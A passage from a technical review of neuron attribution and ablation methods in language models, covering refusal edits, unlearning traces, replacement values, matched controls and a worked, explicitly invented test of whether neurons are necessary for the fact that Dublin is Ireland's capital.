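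Attribution was clearly better than the alternatives at finding expendable rows. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows led to a perplexity of 98 with integrated gradients, 830 with layer-wise relevance propagation (the technique behind RelP), about 140,000 with average activation, and about 360,000 with a combination of weights and activations. The average-activation ranking was very bad even though it was stable, changing little whether it used 8 text samples or 128.

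This result supports using attribution to decide what to prune. It is weaker evidence about a handful of top neurons, because the test removed nearly a third of the rows at a time. Even at the perplexity of 98, the correct tokens had a geometric mean probability of only about 1%.

Eswar and colleagues next studied refusal. They looked for rows that pushed the model toward complying with harmful requests but not with matched harmless ones, and zeroed them. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing about 1–2% of rows raised refusal of prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the harmless prompts. When they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer, refusal averaged 27% for hate and 26% for crime. The targeted edits also lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems by 22 to 34 percentage points and made the model much more likely to refuse harmless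 requests that sound dangerous.

The rows chosen by integrated gradients and by relevance propagation had a Jaccard index of only 3–6%, yet removing either set made the model refuse. Eswar and colleagues call this redundancy, because there are many ways to install refusal, and they make no claim that any set is necessary. (They call a set sufficient if zeroing it is enough to cause refusal, which has nothing to do with whether its activation alone could produce an answer.)

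For compliance, the result looks like the opposite of redundancy. Removing either set stops the model from complying, just as setting either factor to zero in the toy case $y=ab$ makes $y$ zero. Unless the few rows the sets share account for the whole effect, each set passes a test of necessity for compliance, but neither is the only place where compliance is determined. A set of neurons can therefore be necessary for a behavior without being where the behavior is located.

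Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement between rankings on a smaller scale in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*. They gave five models a record with a website's name and IP address and asked for one of the two. They found between one and nine attention heads per model that mattered for this task, then ranked the heads' individual output dimensions, which they call neurons, in two ways. The causal ranking used the fall in the answer's log-probability when they zeroed a dimension. The correlational ranking used information gain, which measures how well a dimension's activation distinguishes requests for network information from ordinary questions.

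The two rankings had the same dimension in first place in only one of the five models. In three others, the top dimensions differed but belonged to the same head, and in the fifth they belonged to different heads. Comparing only first place is a strict test, because two rankings could be very similar and still differ there. The correlational ranking also doesn't use gradients, so the comparison is better evidence about the risks of selecting neurons by their activity than about the accuracy of integrated gradients.

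The neurons that ranked first by measured effect did not always generalize to new data. Kadir and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect requests for network information from either a single neuron or whole heads. In four models, the top-ranked neuron did nearly as well as the heads on data like that used to find it, with an AUC of at least 0.969. On records from another source, the single neuron did worse than guessing in three of the five models, while the heads kept an AUC of at least 0.971. The models in this test were copying text from the prompt, not recalling facts, but a claim about one neuron still needs testing on data not used to select it.

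### Selective damage to whole domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence that attribution finds neurons with a particular function. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, they studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, grouped into four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). For each task, they used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model, and intervened on them while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they didn't.

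The experiment paired each prompt with one that had a different correct answer, such as "86 + 15 =" with "86 + 16 =". It then replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the paired prompt, rather than suppressing them. Han and colleagues point out that this actively misleads the model. They repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, setting the activations to zero instead, and the table compares the average drops in accuracy.

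| Source of the neurons | Partner's activations, same domain | Partner's activations, other domains | Zeros, same domain | Zeros, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6% | 0.4% | 8.5% | 0.7% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9% | 2.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Social reasoning | 5.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Both methods did more damage in the target domain than in the others, so attribution does find neurons that matter more to that domain. But setting the neurons to zero only removed their contribution, and the rest of the model kept most of its accuracy even within the domain. For formal reasoning, misleading values did five times as much harm as zeros.

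The losses are much smaller than those in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, possibly because the designs differ. Han and colleagues were testing whether different tasks share neurons, so they never tested a task's neurons on that same task. They also removed a share of neurons about one-tenth as large, from much bigger models. When they raised the share in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.1% to 5%, still using the partner's activations, the loss within domains rose from 18% to 43%, but the loss in other domains also rose, from about 2% to 17%.

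### Why a skill might depend on its neurons when a fact does not

Part of the contrast between skills and facts comes from how researchers measure removal. A necessity of 0.5 for addition means that the model loses about half its correct answers, beyond what it would lose from random damage. It might well still get a particular sum right. Erasing knowledge neurons in LLaMA3-8B removed about 30% of answers under the original wording. That looks like failure because the aim was to remove each fact, but the same figure for a skill would count as substantial necessity.

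The task audits also removed far more neurons, around 2,000 at a time, whereas Dai and colleagues suppressed about four. Liu and colleagues found that turning off thousands of neurons greatly reduces performance on factual relations too, such as which constellation a star belongs to. None of these audits made a fair comparison between single facts and skills, which would require removing the same number of neurons from the same model, with the same random control.

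There may also be a real difference between how the model does arithmetic and how it recalls facts. Every addition problem relies on some of the same steps, and the answer is wrong if any of them is slightly off. No familiar phrase helps the model guess that 47 + 63 is 110. The training text links "Dublin" to Ireland in many ways, and the word only has to score higher than "Cork". The numbers for the Mary and John task fit this explanation, since the model there favors the right name by a wide margin and has several heads that can copy it.

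Selecting neurons that recur across many examples also works better for skills than for facts. It picks out what the examples have in common, which is usually what the experimenter wants to remove when the target is a skill, but not when it is a fact. Neurons that recur across questions about capitals may indicate that the answer is a city, but the neurons that separate Dublin from Paris will differ from one question to the next.

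*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares attribution with causal effect for sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the 256 features that recurred across at least half the examples of the Mary and John task left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. The study concludes that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name vary between examples. The individual sets were probably much larger than the shared one, so size may explain some of the difference in effect. If the same is true of facts, an experimenter would have to find the neurons for each fact separately, and couldn't rely on repetition across facts to filter out noise.

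### When the answer disappears but the information stays

Suppression can also make a model appear to have lost knowledge that it still has. In the refusal edits, Eswar and colleagues removed 2% of the rows, after which Llama-3.1-8B refused about 93% of the prompts about crime. A test that only counted missing answers would record this as a very successful removal of knowledge, but the edit targeted refusal, and nothing suggests that it deleted the model's knowledge about crime.

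Researchers usually judge unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget chosen material, by what the model says afterward. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong and colleagues (2024) also examined the weights, looking for value vectors in MLP layers that promote words connected with a given concept. They found that existing unlearning methods mostly kept the model from using these vectors but left them in place. A prompt that gets around this suppression may therefore bring the information back.

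If their check finds a vector that carries a concept after unlearning, the information has survived. But the absence of that vector doesn't establish that the information is gone, because other parts of the model may still hold it, for the same reasons that a fact is hard to suppress.

Setting activations to zero during a run doesn't change the weights, so they still contain everything the model learned. Even if suppressing four neurons made "Dublin" disappear under every wording of the question, those neurons might only help the model recognize the subject or the type of answer. The link between Ireland and Dublin could then be intact in other neurons that no longer receive the right input.

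## How to test whether a set of neurons is necessary for a fact

Suppose an attribution method has selected four neurons, A to D, for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and an experimenter wants to know whether the model needs them to state that fact. (All results for these neurons are invented.) The experimenter has ten wordings of the question "What is the capital of Ireland?" The method used five to select the neurons, and the experimenter holds out the other five for a later test. The intact model answers "Dublin" on all five selection wordings and four of the held-out ones.

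### Deciding what counts as removal

The experimenter should define removal before running the test, because afterward they could describe almost any drop in probability as removal. Here the fact counts as removed if "Dublin" is no longer the top answer on any of the nine wordings that the intact model answered correctly.

The criterion applies separately to each wording of the prompt. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats necessity as a claim that the output for a specific input would have been different without the component. An average change over many prompts doesn't show that the component was necessary for any particular prompt.

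The experimenter should also check that the code suppresses the intended neurons. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a program meant to zero single attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The program instead zeroed part of the attention layer's output, after the layer had mixed the heads together. The effects it gave for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same mistake is possible with MLP neurons, because every number in an MLP layer's output combines contributions from all its neurons. The experimenter therefore has to zero a neuron's activation before the layer's output matrix is applied.

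### Measuring the lead over the best rival

Probability alone is a poor measure, for the reasons given earlier, and the top answer alone doesn't show how close the model came to changing it. The margin over the best rival covers both. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, it is

$$\text{margin}=z_{\text{Dublin}}-\max_{t\ne\text{Dublin}}z_t$$

It is positive exactly when "Dublin" is the top answer, and its size is the lead.

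The usual advice is to measure the logit difference between the right answer and one wrong answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) favors this measure because components contribute additively to logits but not to probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) adds that measuring probability can hide components that work against the answer. In one of its tests, the correct name started with a probability of only 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that, and measuring probability missed one of two heads known to work against the answer.

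A test of necessity can mislead if it compares the correct answer with only one fixed alternative. After an ablation, "Dublin" may still score higher than "Cork" even though "the" now scores higher than both. Comparing the correct answer with the highest-scoring alternative after each ablation avoids this.

### Suppressing the neurons singly and together

The table gives the invented results for "The capital of Ireland is ___". As in the earlier example, the only possible tokens are Dublin, Cork and London, with logits of 9, 7 and 6 in the intact model.

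| Neurons set to zero | Probability of "Dublin" | Margin | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 2.0 | Dublin |
| Any one of A to D | 0.82 | 1.8 | Dublin |
| A to D | 0.57 | 0.6 | Dublin |
| E and F | 0.82 | 1.8 | Dublin |
| A to F | 0.33 | −0.4 | Cork |

Suppressing neurons A to D one at a time lowers the score for "Dublin" by 0.2 each, or 0.8 in total, but suppressing all four together lowers it by 1.4. The neurons are partly redundant, which single ablations can't reveal. "Dublin" is still the top answer, though, so the four neurons are not necessary on this prompt.

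The experimenter then looks for backup neurons. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, ranks the remaining neurons by how much their effect grows once A to D are off. Suppose it finds E and F, which have little effect by themselves. With all six off, the model outputs "Cork".

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a real group of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. Six neurons in six layers promote words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an". They measured damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the output probabilities are unchanged and grows the more they change. Suppressing all six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" gave a median divergence of 4.99, while suppressing six random neurons had almost no effect.

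They then tested all 64 subsets of the six-neuron group on 100 prompts, with nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers switched off. Removing any single neuron left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing the most effective pair raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. So the group is necessary even though no single member is. But in another group, which helps the model copy text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

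Shilov and colleagues call a group of neurons necessary on a prompt if suppressing it causes a divergence of at least 0.7. This standard is weaker than requiring the answer to change. If the probability of "Dublin" falls from 0.99 to 0.45 and the remaining probability spreads over many other tokens in proportion to their earlier probabilities, the divergence is 0.74, but "Dublin" still ranks first.

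Once a joint ablation works, the experimenter should restore the neurons one at a time to check whether the set is minimal, meaning that none of its neurons can be left out. Adding neurons to a necessary set usually gives another necessary set, so without this check even the whole model counts as necessary for every fact. If the answer returns each time one of A to F is restored while the others stay ablated, the set is minimal, though other minimal sets may exist.

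### Choosing a replacement value

These results depend on setting activations to zero. Setting them to their means instead should have a similar effect on neurons whose average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated units that matter for grammar in several models, using both methods, and compared the resulting drops in accuracy. The drops from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988 in the Llama and Mistral models and three others, all of which had average activations near zero. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, where many units had averages further from zero.

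A replacement can do harm in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or enters a state that it never met in training. Only deletion is relevant to necessity. To reduce spoofing, the method searches for the constant that does the least damage:

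$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathcal L\big(M_a(x),\,M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal L$ measures the difference between them. The average is over a sample of prompts. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can give a smaller average difference than $a^*$. Values drawn at random from other prompts can't either.

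The difference can be large. On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. These components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the gap may be smaller for neurons that are usually near zero. Still, the result suggests that much of the damage in ablation experiments comes from the replacement value rather than the missing component.

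The choice of prompts matters when testing a single fact. If the sample contains only questions about Ireland's capital, both the best constant and the mean will be close to the neurons' usual activations on those questions, so substituting either one will remove almost nothing. A sample covering many capitals avoids this problem, but its mean may still carry the information that the answer is a city. Averaging over ordinary text removes most of that information too.

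In most situations, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend taking activations from a similar prompt, such as one about France, because the model normally produces such values. Zhang and Nanda give evidence for this from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues had found a clear peak in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL after adding noise to a fact's subject. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in another subject instead, the peak was a fifth to a half as high. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information.

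Swapping in an activation from the French prompt has a drawback that newer work has made clearer. On the dose axis of Ahmad and colleagues, the swap reverses the Irish signal instead of just removing it. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to Dublin's lead over Paris on the Irish prompt and subtract 2 on the French one. A third component subtracts 1 on the Irish prompt and adds 1 on the French one. The lead on the Irish prompt is 3. Setting one neuron to zero reduces the lead to 1, so the model still answers "Dublin". Giving that neuron its French value instead reduces the lead to −1, so the model answers "Paris".

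Two neurons can each flip a model's answer without either being necessary for it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs pairs of prompts with this property and notes that the results look like self-repair, although no component has compensated for anything.

The survival of an answer is therefore clearer evidence than its loss. If "Dublin" survives a replacement that carries no information about Ireland, the model didn't need the original activations on that prompt. If "Dublin" disappears, spoofing may be the reason, so the experimenter should try several replacement values. Suppose that with A to F ablated, the margin of "Dublin" over "Cork" is −0.4 with zeros, −0.3 with means over many capitals and −0.1 with optimal constants. "Cork" scores higher in all three cases, so the result doesn't depend on using zeros.

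### Comparing with matched neurons

Suppressing any six neurons does some damage, so the experimenter needs to compare the effect with that of suppressing six comparable neurons. In the study of syntactic agreement, mean ablation of the selected 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, while ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%. Tests with fixed thresholds need this comparison too. Shilov and colleagues found groups that passed their tests on 10.3% of new prompts, but randomly shuffled groups passed on 3%.

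The first thing to match is the layer. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. Suppressing the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on prompts not used to choose them, compared with averages of 0.029 and 0.051 for the two kinds of control. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the selected one, the p-value is

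$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

No set did, so $p$ was about 0.001. A few draws can be very misleading. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports a case in which the selected heads lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points. Ten control sets from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average, but individual results ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1.

Control neurons from the right layer may still be inactive on the Irish prompt, and suppressing inactive neurons changes nothing. The controls should therefore remove about as much from the residual stream as the tested set $S$ does, measured by the length of the vector $\sum_{i\in S}m_iv_i$. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this for sparse-autoencoder features by adding random features until the length is close enough to the target.

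*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a different control in image classifiers. It takes the change that an ablation makes and shuffles its entries, which keeps the change's size and location but destroys its content. In one family of models, the shuffled changes did almost exactly as much damage as the real ablations. In another model, the real ablations did up to 4.2 percentage points more damage. A researcher who looked only at the real ablations in the first family would have mistaken sensitivity to any disturbance for evidence about what the blocks compute.

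The third property to match is effect size. Attribution selects influential neurons, so they will tend to affect the output more than random ones even if they have nothing to do with Ireland. Balogh acknowledges this about the neurons that recurred among his top scorers, and expects them to stand out less when compared with neurons of equal causal influence. For the Dublin test, the experimenter can choose controls that change the output about as much on ordinary text, but shouldn't match them on their effect on "Dublin", because that is the effect being tested.

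The search for backups also needs a control. A search that can try thousands of neurons until the answer changes will probably succeed from many starting points, so the experimenter should run the same search from the random sets, allowing the same number of additions. If the model still answers "Dublin" when each of 1,000 matched sets of six is suppressed, and also when the search adds two neurons to each of 20 matched sets of four, the result for A to F is unlikely to be due to general damage.

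### New wordings and other facts

So far the experimenter has tested only the wordings used to select the neurons. Suppose that zeroing A to F removes "Dublin" on all five of those, but on only one of the four held-out wordings that the intact model got right. The neurons are then necessary on six prompts, but not for the fact in general. A low consistency score would have been an early sign of this. The experimenter can select neurons again using all ten wordings, but will then need new wordings for the next test.

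The experimenter should also test other capitals and other facts about Ireland, which are the most likely to share neurons with the target, as well as unrelated questions and perplexity on ordinary text. Suppose ablating the six neurons makes the model miss 9 of 40 other capitals, compared with an average of 1 for the matched sets, and hardly any unrelated questions. The six neurons would then seem to be partly about capitals in general. Ablation can't lower accuracy on questions the intact model already gets wrong, so the experimenter should choose questions it answers correctly. GPT-2 Small, for example, scored 0% on Huang's arithmetic task before any ablation.

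Evidence that a component is specific to one task can also weaken with more data. Huang's selected heads seemed to matter more for copying than for arithmetic in a first run ($p=0.078$, measured by log-probability), but a larger run gave $p=0.274$.

### What each result supports

Testing whether a set of neurons is sufficient for a fact requires a separate experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. But the test it describes inserts the component's activation into a run on another prompt, where the rest of the model is also active. A set may therefore pass this test without being sufficient by the paper's definition.

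A test that keeps only the selected neurons in certain layers also needs a check that those layers matter. If the model still answers "Dublin" with every neuron in those layers off, getting the same answer with six kept on is not evidence that those six matter. Shilov and colleagues include this check. The replacement value matters especially in tests of this kind. In *Through the Looking Glass*, replacing neurons with their mean values preserved only 5% of predictions, nearly as few as using resampled values and far fewer than using zeros.

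| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The margin falls more than with matched sets, but "Dublin" stays first | The set contributes on this prompt |
| "Dublin" loses first place under several replacement values, but not with matched sets | The set is necessary on this prompt |
| The same happens, but "Dublin" returns when any one neuron is switched back on | The set is necessary on this prompt, and minimal |
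| "Dublin" disappears on every held-out wording, and other facts mostly survive | The set is necessary across the wordings tested, and fairly specific |
| "Dublin" disappears, but so do many unrelated answers, or matched sets do the same | General damage, with no claim about this fact |
| Only activations from the French prompt change the answer | The set can control the answer |
| Irish activations bring out "Dublin" on the French prompt | The set is sufficient in that context |
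| "Dublin" survives with only the set active in layers that the answer needs | The set is sufficient within those layers |
| Nothing changes | The set is not necessary on this prompt, but may still contribute in the intact model |

For the reasons given earlier, no row supports the claim that the neurons store the fact.

### Costs and disputes

Six known neurons have 64 subsets, so testing all of them on nine wordings takes only 576 runs. Finding unknown members takes many more, because the number of possible sets grows rapidly with the number of candidate neurons. Conditional co-ablation avoids testing most of these sets, but in BERT-base it still requires two runs for each of about 36,860 remaining neurons, or about 74,000 runs per wording. Gong and colleagues found that a gradient approximation of the same comparison recovered the backup heads in GPT-2 Small almost as well, with an AUC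 of 0.938 instead of 0.941. However, they worked with 141 heads, and the approximation could miss more among tens of thousands of neurons.

Masking a larger set of neurons does more damage to a model's general performance. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) masked neurons in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that were highly active when the model judged toxicity and sentiment. Masking ten hurt those judgments and left performance on science questions largely intact. Masking 30 or more substantially reduced performance on the science questions, whether the neurons were selected or random. The limit varies greatly. Liu and colleagues could switch off 3,000 random neurons in Llama-2 with little effect. One way to find the limit is to increase the number of random neurons until they do as much damage as the selected ones, as *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) does.

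Researchers also disagree about what it means when removing a component changes nothing. Some hold that the component can still matter in the intact model. Their best example is the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small, which supply nearly all of the margin for "Mary" even though suppressing them barely reduces it. An explanation of how the model arrives at "Mary" would be wrong if it left these heads out. Heimersheim and Nanda take this view when they write that backups make the heads look less important than they are. That kind of importance matters little to someone who wants to delete a fact, because the model still gives the answer after the component is removed.

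Both sides can accept the same measurements, since one asks what produced the answer and the other asks what the answer depends on. It is harder to show that a neuron contributes when removing it has no effect. For the name movers, the direct effect on the logits is good evidence. But that measure misses neurons that work mainly through later components, so for those the experimenter has to hold the compensating components fixed or remove the backups first.

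Lin and Liu (*Position*, 2026) argue that papers should state the assumptions behind such causal claims, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section on these assumptions. For A to F, one assumption is that no other neuron would take over under an untested wording, but tests on the held-out wordings have already shown this to be false.
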